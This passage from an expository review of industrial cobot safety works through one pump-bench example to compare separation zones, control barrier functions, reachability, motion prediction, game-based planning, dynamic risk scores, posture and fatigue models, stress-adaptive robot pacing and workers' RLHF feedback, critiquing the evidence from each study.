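Compliant joints contain springs or dampers that give way in a collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe several designs, but they don't report how much each one reduces the force. In the spring model, a compliant joint separates the hand from part of the robot's mass. Halving the effective mass would raise the permitted speed near a trapped hand by 41%, but it would make almost no difference for a free hand. A springy arm is also harder to position accurately, which is a drawback when it has to line up with a screw.

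Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes a stiff arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and they report higher permitted speeds in simulations. But the controller has very little time to act, because in the spring model the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds for a free hand and 23 for a clamped one. Foam cushions the impact from the moment of contact, even if the software fails.

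### Designing for contact

All of these measures are designed for accidental contact. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should also plan for people to touch robots on purpose. They use "somatic safety" to mean that people learn to be safe around a robot through their bodies, by holding it, pushing it and feeling how it responds, as well as through rules and risk assessments.

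They developed the idea in five three-day workshops with professional dancers, some of whom had disabilities and wore prostheses. They linked two Franka arms so that the second copied the first. One dancer moved the first arm by hand while another danced with the second, and two colleagues stood by with emergency stop buttons.

The arms' safety limits hindered this learning. When a dancer moved an arm too fast or too far, it froze without warning. The dancers wiggled it to find the limit but never could predict it reliably. Benford and colleagues suggest that a robot should resist increasingly as it nears a limit, so that people can feel the limit coming. They also propose handles and finger holds, because someone holding an arm can feel where it is going and push off from it.

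One incident shows both the value and the weakness of relying on people. A recording made on one arm was mistakenly played back on the other, which swung towards the legs of a dancer leaning back on cushions. People in the room noticed that something was wrong and grew tense over about ten seconds, but nobody spoke. A colleague pressed the emergency stop only when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. The cushions, which were there for safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

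The study offers design ideas but can't show that touching robots makes people safer. It involved a few experts in physical contact, who moved slowly and had someone watching them the whole time. A worker on a night shift has none of these advantages. Benford and colleagues intend their approach to add to conventional safety measures, and accept that keeping people and robots apart may be sensible in industry.

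Some of their ideas would still suit the pump bench. A worker could rest a hand on a padded grip on the arm as it approaches, and would feel it start to move before seeing it. Resistance that builds gradually would also startle the worker less than a sudden stop. But the grip would have to sit where the arm can't trap the hand holding it, and the force limits would still have to protect the other hand.

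## Predicting the person and replanning the motion

Distance and force limits slow the arm at the pump bench largely because the controller has so little information about the worker. It has to allow for the most dangerous movement the worker could make, even when they are standing still. With more information, it could move the arm faster within the same limits.

Some methods use only better information about the robot. Others measure how the person is moving, predict where their hands will go, or plan around the choices they might make. Methods that rely more on predictions depend more on the person behaving as expected.

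### Zones that shrink when the arm can stop quickly

The most cautious change is to keep the assumption that a person may approach at 1.6 m/s, but to calculate how quickly the arm can really stop. Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration through online scaling*, did this for a Franka arm. They modelled the arm and the person as sets of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The controller repeats these steps throughout the task:

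1. It calculates the arm's position and speed at the end of the reaction time.
2. It finds the shortest stop that the motors can manage from there without exceeding their torque limits.
3. It adds up how far the arm would travel along the line between it and the person during that stop, and how far the person could walk in the meantime.
4. It enlarges the arm's capsules by this distance. If they now touch the person's capsules, the arm stops.

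The zone is therefore small when the arm is slow or moving across that line. The zone grows as much when the arm moves away from the person as when it moves towards them, because the calculation treats both directions the same. If the controller can't find a stop in time, it uses the worst-case stopping time.

The researchers compared this with a fixed zone and with a simpler dynamic method that tries ten preset stopping times. They simulated 100 random tasks with each method while a simulated person kept walking in and out of the arm's reach. Each task would take 10 seconds without interruptions.

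| Average result | Fixed zone | Ten preset stopping times | Calculated shortest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.40 s | 0.12 s | 0.10 s |
| Zone radius | 1.58 m | 0.31 to 0.38 m | 0.28 to 0.30 m |
| Task time | 29.2 s | 13.1 s | 12.1 s |
| Arm active while the person was within reach | 0% | 80% | 82% |

In a single run with a real arm, a 30-second task took 96.3 seconds with the fixed zone, 51.5 seconds with the simpler dynamic method's preset times and 37.8 seconds with the new method's calculated stop. The calculated stop took 60.8% less time than the fixed zone and 26.5% less than the preset times.

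A single run is weak evidence, but a larger experiment gave similar results. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024), 27 volunteers walked along taped paths beside the arm. The calculated stop reduced the task time by 60.7% compared with the fixed zone. In a second test, on a path around the robot's table, it reduced the task time by 17.3% compared with the preset times.

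The comparison with the fixed zone overstates the benefit of the calculation. That zone had a radius of 1.58 m, but the arm can reach only 0.86 m, so the arm could never move while anyone was within reach. The saving of roughly 17 to 27% over another dynamic method is a better measure.

The small zones in the simulation also leave little room for error. A person walks about 17 cm in the 0.005 seconds the system takes to react and the 0.10 seconds the robot takes, on average, to stop. That leaves roughly 12 cm of the radius for the thickness of the arm, its movement and all measurement errors. By comparison, Parma and colleagues' allowance in the separation formula was 25 cm. In the 2024 experiment, the camera limited the controller to 20 updates a second, and a person can walk 8 cm between updates.

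At the pump bench, even the smallest of these zones would stop the arm while the worker's hands are 20 cm from the screwdriver. The method is more useful when the worker and the arm take turns, because the worker wouldn't have to step back as far before the arm could start.

### Control barrier functions

Parma and colleagues replace the standard formula's fixed walking speed of 1.6 m/s with the person's measured speed and acceleration. They use these measurements in a control barrier function, a number that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive otherwise, combined with a rule meant to keep it from falling below zero.

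To calculate the number, the controller works out what would happen if the arm had to stop now. The arm would continue at its current speed for the reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brake at 2.5 m/s². The person would keep their current acceleration. The smallest gap between them during this imagined stop is d_min. It doesn't always occur at the end, because the person may be backing away faster than the arm is approaching by then. The barrier function is

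h = d_min − C

where C is the minimum distance, here 0.25 m. The safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero.

The controller then restricts each command, 500 times a second, so that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant, 9.65 per second in one of the two controllers. If the margin h is 10 cm, it may shrink at up to 97 cm/s. At 1 cm it may shrink at only about 10 cm/s, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows down gradually as it approaches the limit. A program like this, which checks each robot command and changes it if it would break a safety condition, is called a safety filter.

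Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s towards a worker who is standing still 0.6 m away. The arm would travel 12.5 cm before stopping, so the smallest gap would be 47.5 cm. With that margin of 22.5 cm, the arm can keep moving at about this speed for now. The standard formula would allow only 0.13 m/s.

This is the main reason the two new controllers completed far more laps than standard SSM in the simulated pick-and-place task. Of the two, Method I lets the arm swerve freely from its path, while Method II slows it along the path and permits only limited deviations.

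| Controller | Laps | Target points reached | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSM | 41 | 100% | Not measured (arm stays on its path) |
| Method I | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm |
| Method II | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm |

Method I's 994 laps mean little, because the arm missed more than a third of its target points and sometimes swerved into the operator's space. Method II is much better but not good enough for driving screws. If the arm missed 7% of screw positions at random, only about 64% of pumps would have all six screws. The gap between 789 and 41 laps leaves plenty of time for the arm to go back and drive the missing ones.

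The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on speed. Parma and colleagues tuned their settings partly to reduce safety violations, but they don't report how many violations remained. In a test with a real arm and a person, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person after h had become negative. The person's movement had changed faster than the controller's estimate, and the arm couldn't reverse immediately. The researchers call this potentially hazardous and suggest increasing C, which would slow the arm again.

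The paper nevertheless concludes that its framework "mathematically guarantees safety". The guarantee applies to people who move as the model assumes, and the person in the test evidently didn't always do so.

### Where a hand could go and where it will probably go

A person could move in many ways over the next fraction of a second, and constant acceleration is only one of them. Reachability analysis covers every movement possible within set limits on how fast a body part can move and accelerate.

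Until it reaches its top speed, a hand that starts from rest and accelerates at up to a can be anywhere within ½at² of its starting point after time t. Suppose its maximum acceleration is 10 m/s² and its top speed is 2 m/s. The hand could then travel 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, 20 cm in 0.2 seconds and 40 cm in 0.3 seconds. If the controller assumed 2 m/s from the start, as the standard for fixed safeguards does, the distances would be 20, 40 and 60 cm.

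The controller checks a short piece of the planned motion followed by a complete stop. If the arm can't meet the person's hand before stopping, it carries out that piece while the controller checks the next one. If a check fails, the arm makes the stop that passed the previous check. Scalera and colleagues cite work by Beckert, Pereira and Althoff that follows this principle and considers every possible human behaviour.

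If the arm can stop very quickly, this could in principle let the person and the robot work at the same time. With the braking values from Parma and colleagues' example, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s needs 0.25 seconds to stop. The person's hand could travel 30 cm in that time, which is too far at the pump bench, where the gap is 20 cm. If the arm instead reacted in 0.05 seconds and braked at 5 m/s², it would stop in 0.1 seconds. The arm would travel 2 cm and the hand at most 5 cm, leaving 13 cm of the gap.

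The sensors would then be the main obstacle. With a camera that takes 20 images a second, the gap between two images could use up the whole 0.05 seconds. The best camera system in Bermuth and colleagues' tests also had errors of up to 25 cm in locating the wrist, almost twice the remaining margin.

Learned motion prediction uses a model trained on recordings of people to estimate where a person's hand will probably be. In *Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Careless Humans*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2024) list many such models, from simple statistical models of how one action follows another to neural networks.

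Prediction is most useful over longer periods. After one second, the hand in the example could be anywhere within 1.8 m of where it started. That area covers the whole bench, so it doesn't help the robot choose a path. If the robot can predict that the worker will probably reach for the next seal, it can use the other end of the bench.

Even a model that predicts a worker's reaches correctly 99% of the time will be wrong 50 times in a shift of 5,000 reaches. The arm won't be in the way most of those times, but mistakes are probably more common when something unusual happens, such as a screw jamming, and the worker may then reach right under the arm.

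It therefore makes sense to use predictions to choose a path and reachability to decide whether the arm must stop. A wrong prediction then wastes time, but the arm still stops when it must. Parma and colleagues suggest using probabilistic forecasts to reduce their allowance C, which is riskier because a wrong forecast would also reduce the person's protection.

### Choosing another path

Taking a longer path around a person is often better than slowing down to pass close by. Suppose the arm can carry a housing 1 m along a direct path near the worker, where it may move at only 0.13 m/s, or 1.6 m around the far side of the bench at 1 m/s. The direct path takes almost eight seconds and the detour takes 1.6 seconds. A planner that minimises distance chooses the direct path, while a human-aware planner includes the expected slowdown and chooses the detour.

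*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) applies the speed limit from the separation formula to this kind of planning when the robot has only an uncertain estimate of the person's position. The planned motion can still be a poor choice if the worker moves to the other side just after the arm starts moving.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) deals with this by running two programs in parallel. One plans a path without applying the safety rules. The other slows the arm along that path to comply with ISO's limits, and requests a new path when the arm becomes too slow. This division is sensible because the second program enforces the limits on any path, so a bad plan can waste time but can't make the arm move faster than ISO allows.

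Several robots carrying one part are harder to redirect because they have to stay in formation. Lippi and Marino (2018), in *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios*, slow all the robots together according to a safety index, which rises when the person is further away or the gap is growing. If slowing down isn't enough, the robots interrupt the task and resume it once the index recovers. Lippi and Marino tested this only in simulation and assumed the robots already had the person's position.

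Changing the path has drawbacks too. Parma and colleagues warn that an arm that leaves its path can hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. A worker who has watched the arm take the same route 200 times may put a hand where the new route goes. Replanning also can't help with the last few centimetres at the pump bench, since the screw holes are next to the worker's fingers whichever route the arm takes.

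### Planning around a person's choices

A person can also disrupt the robot's work by moving a part or finishing steps in a different order. One way to plan for this is to treat the task as a game. *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) describes a version in which the robot and the person take turns and each state records where the robot and the objects are. The game counts only the energy used by the robot's moves.

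A winning strategy completes the task whatever the person does. Often no such strategy exists. The worker at the pump bench, for example, could always take the housing away. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder therefore look for an admissible strategy, which means that no other strategy does at least as well against every possible behaviour and better against at least one. According to CU Boulder's *Robot regret*, Morteza Lahijanian, Karan Muvvala and Qi Heng Ho presented their new algorithms for finding such strategies in August 2025.

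The group also uses the idea of regret, which here is a number and not a feeling. It is the difference between what an action cost and what the best alternative would have cost, given what the person then did. *Let's Collaborate* (2022) gives the example of a robot that can build a small arch either near a person, who might interfere, or in another place:

| Robot's choice | Regret if the person interferes | Regret if not | Largest regret |
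|---|---|---|---|
| Build near the person | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Build elsewhere | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The regret-minimising robot builds near the person because doing so uses at most 2 more units of energy than the best choice. If it assumed that the person would interfere, it would build elsewhere.

Minimising regret alone can't keep people safe. The numbers in this example measure the robot's energy, so minimising it can bring the robot closer to people. A designer has to add safety as a separate condition.

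A robot's strategy determines how much it relies on the person to cooperate. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) gives an example in which an arm can put a box in one of two places. Only the arm can reach the first, which takes more effort to use but guarantees success. The second takes less effort, but the person can reach it too and can then force the robot to break a rule about where the box may never go. One admissible strategy keeps the guarantee, while a more optimistic one saves effort and relies on the person to cooperate. That reliance may be acceptable if breaking the rule means a misplaced box, but not if it means a blade near someone's hand.

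In CU Boulder's description of how the method might work in a car factory, the robot first tries to fix a person's mistakes without endangering the person, and if that fails, it may move its work to a safer area. The university reports no factory results or measurements of injury risk. The published model also assumes turn-taking, so it is a poor match for work in which the hand and the screwdriver move at the same time. The approach seems better suited to deciding where to put the next housing than to preventing a collision.

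### Planning for careless co-workers

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues propose a planner for a robot that brings parts to several workers, some of whom may ignore alarms. An alarm tells a worker to wait if their part isn't ready, and someone who reaches in anyway may get in the robot's way. The planner predicts when each worker will need the next part and tries to deliver it by then so that no alarm is needed, giving priority to careless workers.

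The robot measures relative carelessness by dividing a worker's violations by the total for all workers. The researchers simulated a packaging line 2,000 times with four people, some of whom ignored alarms half the time. On average, there were 73% fewer violations and efficiency was about 10% higher than with a planner that treated everyone equally. On a simulated assembly line with two people, there were 97% fewer violations.

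These are large improvements, but the simulation makes the same assumptions as the planner. Each simulated worker has a fixed level of carelessness, whereas real people get tired. The robot also always detects correctly what everyone is doing, although real sensors make mistakes. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and note that any safety guarantee is only as good as the model of human behaviour behind it. According to Washington State University's *Robot planning tool accounts for human carelessness*, they plan to test the method with real robots and people.

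Under the formula for carelessness, the first worker to ignore an alarm gets a score of 1 while everyone else has 0. The planner's objective then gives no weight to delivering the others' parts on time until a second person ignores an alarm. Workers might learn to ignore alarms to get their parts sooner. A factory would also have to record each worker's violations, which adds to the surveillance that EU-OSHA's survey associates with cobots.

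The method wouldn't help at the pump bench. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues note that a robot with only one co-worker doesn't need a carelessness score, because it just has to have the next part ready in time.

### Scoring the danger from moment to moment

Unlike a conventional risk assessment, which is done before anyone uses the cell, dynamic risk assessment recalculates the danger as people and robots move. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score made of three parts, each between 0 and 1.

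- **Distance.** The score is 1 at or below the minimum safe distance, falls exponentially beyond it and is 0 outside the arm's reach.
- **Speed.** Three quarters of this score depend on how far the robot's speed exceeds 250 mm/s, and one quarter on how directly it is moving towards the person.
- **Head direction.** The score is 0 if the person is facing the robot's tool and rises towards 1 as they turn away.

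The total is a weighted average in which head direction counts twice as much as each of the others:

R = (r_distance + r_speed + 2 × r_head) / 4

Suppose the arm at the pump bench is moving towards the worker at 0.5 m/s, inside the minimum distance, and the speed score reaches its maximum at 1 m/s. The total is 0.33 if the worker is facing the tool and about 0.83 if they are looking sideways at the seal tray. A distance formula would give the same result in both cases, although a worker facing the tool is more likely to pull their hands back.

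However, the weights can produce strange rankings. An arm heading straight for a worker at full speed, inside the minimum distance, scores only 0.5 if the worker is facing it. An arm moving away at 300 mm/s from someone near the edge of its reach scores slightly more if that person has their back turned. The total is also zero whenever the arm is slower than 250 mm/s, although the spring model for contact forces gives a limit of about 130 mm/s for a trapped hand.

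Katranis and colleagues illustrated the method with recordings of two handovers by a UR10 cobot, one dangerous and one not. The arm moved almost identically in both, so the speed scores barely differed. But in the dangerous handover, the person came close to the robot earlier and the distance score stayed high for longer. This shows that the score can help identify where a hazard comes from, but not that it predicts injuries or that a robot could safely use it to set its speed.

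At present, the score is more useful for finding moments in a recording for an assessor to review than for setting the arm's speed. In a review, a wrong score wastes some of the assessor's time or makes them miss a hazard that other checks may still find. If the score set the arm's speed, an error could lead directly to a collision.

### When the person does something unexpected

All of these methods make assumptions about the person, and the consequences of a wrong assumption vary:

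| Method | Main assumption | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic zones | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | The arm starts braking too late |
| Control barrier function | The person's acceleration stays about the same during a stop | The arm gets too close, then brakes or backs away |
| Reachability analysis | The body stays within set limits on speed and acceleration | The hand reaches the arm before it has stopped |
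| Learned prediction | The person behaves like the people in the recordings | The arm moves to where the hand is going |
| Game-based planning | The person chooses from a list of possible moves | The plan contains no response |
| Carelessness planning | The robot knows which step each person is doing | The robot delivers a part while a hand is in the way |

In the earlier example, a worker stands still 0.6 m from an arm that approaches at 0.5 m/s, as the control barrier function would allow. If a screw rolled off the bench and the worker lunged for it, reaching 1.6 m/s instantly, they would hit the arm after about 0.3 seconds, while it was still moving at about 0.13 m/s.

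People need time to get up to speed. If the worker accelerates at 5 m/s², the arm stops 17 cm from the nearest point the camera is tracking. But the camera tracks the wrist, not the fingers, and a hand is about 18 cm long, so the worker's fingertips could still touch the arm. Under standard SSM, the arm would have been moving at only 0.13 m/s and would have stopped 25 cm away even in the faster lunge.

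The standard formula can also fail, for example when someone stumbles at 3 m/s, but it keeps the same margin all the time. A method based on measured movement reduces the margin when the person seems calm, so a sudden movement from that person would come when the margin is smallest.

Methods that need more information about the person are also more sensitive to sensor errors. Estimating acceleration requires at least three measured positions. If these are 0.05 seconds apart and each is wrong by up to 1 cm, the estimated acceleration can be wrong by up to 16 m/s², which is more than the hand's acceleration limit in the reachability example. Smoothing the data reduces the error but adds delay. If the arm hides the hand from the camera, no formula can correct for the missing measurements.

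In trials with real hands, when Zhang and colleagues made the virtual springs both stronger and longer-ranged, the average minimum gap between the robot arm and the hand grew from about 22 to 30 cm. But the gap grew less for participants who moved quickly, who probably needed the extra distance most. Each setting had only five trials, so this finding is tentative.

People at work are mostly predictable, and a robot that stops needlessly all day has drawbacks. These facts justify using predictions to plan tasks and paths, but they are less convincing as reasons to reduce the margin that protects the person, because recordings of normal shifts contain few of the unusual situations in which many workers have died.

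Dynamic zones have the best case for use in factories now, because most of the improvement comes from knowing the robot better, and an engineer can measure how quickly a robot stops. The most useful evidence about methods that predict people would come from tests in which people move abruptly. Scalera and colleagues asked volunteers to walk at a constant speed and not to let the robot affect them. Researchers could instead record people lunging, stumbling and dropping things at a bench without a robot, replay the movements with a dummy arm beside a real robot, and count how often the two touch.

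## Robots that take strain and stress into account

A worker's welfare depends on strain, fatigue, stress and control over the work as well as on bodily safety. Even if the arm at the pump bench never comes too close to the worker and never exceeds a force limit, the worker may still go home with a sore shoulder from reaching for 1,000 parts, or exhausted from keeping up with the arm.

| Source of harm | Example at the bench | Possible measurement | What the robot could change |
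|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward posture | Reaching far forward for each part | Joint angles from a camera | Where it hands over the part |
| Fatigue | Holding up a housing for a long time | Muscle activity, or load and time | How much of the lifting it does |
| Forced pace | The next part arrives before the seal is in | Heart signals, errors | Its cycle time |
| Startle | The arm suddenly starts beside a hand | Skin conductance | Its speed, distance and smoothness |
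| Constant vigilance | Watching the arm while threading a cable | Gaze, questionnaires | How predictably it moves |
| Loss of control | Being unable to pause | Questionnaires, interviews | Who starts each step |

EU-OSHA notes that cobots can prevent muscle and joint disorders by taking over physical effort, but that repetitive movements or a faster pace beside a cobot can cause the same disorders. Workers who trust a cobot too little become anxious and distracted, while those who trust it too much stop paying attention.

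### Posture and the handover

Ergonomists often score posture with the Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA). An assessor compares the angles of the arms, wrists, neck and trunk with a chart, adds points for repetition and heavy loads, and looks up a total from 1 (acceptable) to 7 (the job needs to change immediately). An upper arm raised forward by up to 20° scores 1, up to 45° scores 2, up to 90° scores 3, and anything higher scores 4. A forearm scores 1 if the elbow is bent by 60 to 100°, and 2 otherwise.

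Software can calculate these scores many times a second. *HandOver* (2025), a study of pointing at 3D objects on a computer, scored movements frame by frame. When the target was far away, one pointing technique put the shoulder outside its neutral range in more than 55% of frames.

A depth camera can give a robot the positions of a person's joints. In *Intent-Handover* (2025), a camera 2.3 m above the floor locates a seated person's shoulders. The software infers which way the person is facing from the horizontal direction perpendicular to the line between the shoulders. It models the space within reach as a sphere around the upper body and picks a handover point that the person can reach comfortably.

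To include a posture score, the robot can work out how the person's arm would have to bend for each possible handover point. Let a be the length of the upper arm and b the distance from elbow to grip. If the point is x in front of the shoulder and y below it, its distance from the shoulder is r = √(x² + y²), and

elbow bend = cos⁻¹((r² − a² − b²) / 2ab)

upper-arm angle = tan⁻¹(x/y) − cos⁻¹((a² + r² − b²) / 2ar)

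Suppose the robot arm at the pump bench hands a worker the 4 kg housing, and the worker's a is 30 cm and b is 35 cm. The last column gives the housing's turning force on the shoulder if one of the worker's arms carries all the weight.

| Handover point | Upper arm raised | Elbow bent | Upper-arm score | Forearm score | Turning force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm in front, 10 cm below | 58° | 41° | 3 | 2 | 23.5 N·m |
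| 45 cm in front, 25 cm below | just under 20° | 76° | 1 | 1 | 17.7 N·m |
| 35 cm in front, 30 cm below | 0° | 90° | 1 | 1 | 13.7 N·m |

The furthest point is clearly the worst. The other two have the same posture scores, although the closest puts 22% less load on the shoulder. If the robot moved the middle point 1 cm further away, the upper-arm score would rise from 1 to 2.

These jumps make it hard for software to search for a better posture, because the score often doesn't show which direction is better. *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes substitutes that closely match the original scores but change gradually with the angles. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (2025) applies a modified score to both arms at once to find joint angles that are comfortable but still let the person push or move the part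 in the required direction. The distance between the wrists has to stay the same because both hands are holding the part.

A 3 cm error in where the camera places the elbow can also change the score of the middle point, because it can make the measured angle of a 30 cm upper arm wrong by about 6°.

A comfortable handover can also conflict with the distance rules. In the earlier SSM example, the robot had to stand still when the person was closer than 49 cm. If the sensor measures to the worker's torso, the moving arm could reach only one of the three points, the one with the worst posture. The integrator could use power and force limiting for the last part of the movement, or have the arm put the housing in the clamp so that nobody has to hold it.

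A good posture can still become tiring. One simple way to model fatigue is

dF/dt = (1 − F) × e / C

where F runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted), e is the muscle's effort as a share of its maximum, and C is a time constant for that person and muscle. If e is 0.2 and C is 200 seconds, F reaches 0.5 after about 12 minutes. If the robot takes half the load, it takes about 23 minutes. A controller could take over more of the lifting as F rises. But this version leaves out recovery during rest, and a C from one worker may be quite wrong for another.

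### Measuring stress

Stress is harder to measure than posture because a camera can't record it directly. The most common tool is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies, more than half of which used this index. People can report their experience directly in a questionnaire, but they usually fill it in after the task, too late for the robot to respond.

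Bodily signals can be measured while people work. Under stress, the heart tends to beat faster and at more even intervals. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance can rise within seconds of a fright. In an experiment described in *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics*, a cobot approached the head, chest and abdomen of 41 volunteers at 0.5 to 1 m/s and stopped 10 to 50 cm away, while a sensor recorded their skin conductance.

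### Speed, distance and predictability

A robot can follow the safety rules and still make work harder. The best evidence comes from *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* (Story, Webb and colleagues, 2022), in which 83 people fitted connectors to pipes that a UR5 cobot brought and held for them. The arm moved at 150, 200 or 250 mm/s, all within the limits of ISO's 2016 specification. Average workload scores were about 12.6, 12.9 and 15.1 respectively. The task was easy and the scores were low, but workload was still about 20% higher at the highest speed than at the lowest.

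Slowing the robot down did not always help, because frustration was about six points higher at the lowest speed than at the other two. Ten participants complained about the slow robot, and some began reading posters on the laboratory wall while they waited.

Story and colleagues found no significant effect of distance, but the test was weak. They set the robot to keep 20 or 30 cm away from people, yet the position of its tool differed by only 3 cm on average between the two settings. Participants could also step back, and the average distance was more than 70 cm. Of the studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed, one found more signs of stress when people worked 1 m from the robot than at 1.5 or 2 m, and several found more stress or anxiety at higher speeds. Many of those speeds were 1 m/s or more, so the findings on speed provide little evidence about slow cobots.

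Predictability sometimes conflicts with efficiency. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (2022), Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues had 48 people sort small parts while a cobot moved cubes around them. In one of four versions, the arm kept to a fixed path and slowed near the person. In another, it continually replanned its path. Replanning cut the average time per cube from 20.0 to 11.8 seconds, but participants ranked the fixed path safest and the replanned path least safe. Their heart rates did not differ significantly between versions.

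### Adjusting to the worker's state

Tusseyeva and colleagues also tried slowing the robot when the person's heart rate rose. A wristband measured the heart rate HR once a second, and the software compared it with HR₀, the person's average from an earlier period:

σ = max((HR − HR₀) / 20, 0)

The controller multiplied the robot's speed limit by 1 − 0.5σ. If a worker's heart rate rose by 10 beats per minute, σ would be 0.5 and the limit would fall by 25%.

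This made the robot 13 to 15% slower per cube without making people feel safer. On the fixed path, the average rating for perceived safety fell from 4.31 to 4.08 out of 5. The researchers suspect that more frequent stops made participants nervous, but the fall was barely significant, so it is only weak evidence that the change made people feel less safe.

Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) had more success in *PRO-MIND*, in which 24 participants sorted objects for recycling with a Franka arm. Their system prepared 15 versions of each movement, from very smooth and slow to very fast. Every 30 seconds, it averaged the time between heartbeats. If the intervals had shortened by more than 0.02 seconds, it switched to a slower version, and if they had lengthened, it could switch to a faster one. The system also used a camera to detect frantic movements, and it kept the robot further away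 when the person seemed to be concentrating hard.

| Robot's behaviour | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Always as fast as possible | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Always as smooth as possible | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Adjusted to the person | 1.64 | 0.02 |

Heart signals indicated about as little stress with the adjusted robot as with the slow one, and participants found the adjusted robot less frustrating. The fast robot had the higher output, but if every error spoiled one box, it would produce 1.58 good boxes a minute, compared with 1.61 for the adjusted robot.

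However, the experiment had no condition in which the robot always worked at a medium pace, so a fixed pace of 1.64 boxes per minute might have had the same benefits without a chest strap. The trigger was also very sensitive, since a drop of 0.02 seconds is roughly the difference between 75 and 77 beats per minute.

The two experiments may disagree because their tasks differed. Participants in Tusseyeva and colleagues' experiment worked independently of the robot, while those in Lagomarsino and colleagues' experiment had to get objects ready in time for it. Changing the robot's pace probably matters more when the person has to keep up with the robot.

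If so, letting workers set the pace themselves could be simpler than monitoring their heart activity. In the studies Bassi and colleagues reviewed, people who could change the robot's speed had less stress in one experiment and a lower workload in another. But another study found a higher workload when people had to operate the system manually, so too much control can be a burden. At the pump bench, a speed dial and a pause button would be a sensible start.

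*PRO-MIND* also took a riskier step by letting the robot come closer when the worker was looking at it. This helped the arm finish in 221.5 seconds on average, compared with 283.5 seconds for a method that slowed down near people. The researchers calculated the second figure by replaying recorded human movements, so the people couldn't react to the slower robot. More importantly, a worker can look at an arm while thinking about something else, and a wrong gaze estimate would reduce their physical protection. Lagomarsino and colleagues leave safety-rated sensors to future work. Until such sensors are in use, attention should only be allowed to enlarge the protective zone.

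### Learning from workers' feedback

A robot can also learn workers' preferences from their judgements of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), software converts these judgements into a numerical reward, and training adjusts the behaviour to increase that reward. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications from 2020 to 2025, selected from 199 records on the method. Each had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the people.

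Researchers usually trained the robots in simulation first, and people then refined the robots' behaviour through ratings, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations. Many studies had fewer than 25 participants. Researchers often measured satisfaction and mental workload, but only one study measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. Researchers have therefore put more effort into testing whether robots can learn from people than whether people feel safe with the trained robots.

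Coroiu and colleagues then tested when to ask for feedback. In a virtual workshop, participants sorted objects from crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. One group got a prompt after every third crate, while the other opened the feedback window whenever they wanted. The researchers analyzed data from 44 people after excluding four who had given no feedback.

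Prompted participants gave more feedback than those who chose when to give it, 9.2 ratings each compared with 5.2, with no clear difference in mental workload. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% in the other group, and the prompted ratings had almost no connection with how safe participants later reported feeling. Among people who chose the moment themselves, the odds of a thumbs up were roughly 2.9 times as high for each step up on the standardised safety scale. The uncertainty is large, but the data clearly support letting workers start the feedback themselves.

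The prompts appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. The robot also didn't learn from the ratings, so the experiment tests the quality of the feedback, not whether RLHF makes a robot safer. The exclusion of four people also shows a practical problem, since a factory can't treat a worker's silence as approval.

### From the laboratory to the factory

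Only two of the 46 studies in Bassi and colleagues' review took place in real workplaces. Of the 1,031 participants, the reviewers could identify just 61 as workers, while 436 were students or researchers and most of the others had no stated occupation. In one of the workplace studies, at a food company, most operators said in interviews that they felt less stress and physical discomfort after cobots arrived. In the other, at manufacturing firms, people spent more time concentrating when they worked with cobots but often withdrew from their surroundings.

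These results are more encouraging than those of EU-OSHA's survey, which associates cobots with more intense work and less autonomy. Both sets of results could be true if cobots make individual tasks easier while employers expect more output, but neither source tests this explanation.

There is even less evidence from factories for the adaptive robots. Tusseyeva and colleagues tested each version for four minutes, and their participants already felt safer in the second run than in the first. Over months, workers might get used to a robot that startled them at first, while a pace tolerable for ten boxes might become exhausting. Laboratory results are useful for choosing what to try, but they don't justify promising a factory less stress or fewer injuries.

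### Objections to measuring workers

Bodily signals are weak evidence of what someone feels. A person's heart can speed up because of fear, lifting a heavy part or drinking coffee. *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* notes that such signals also respond to the demands of the task, the difficulty of coordinating and how reliable the system seems. Tusseyeva and colleagues stopped using skin conductance as a measure because it rose steadily as people moved their arms, regardless of what the robot did.

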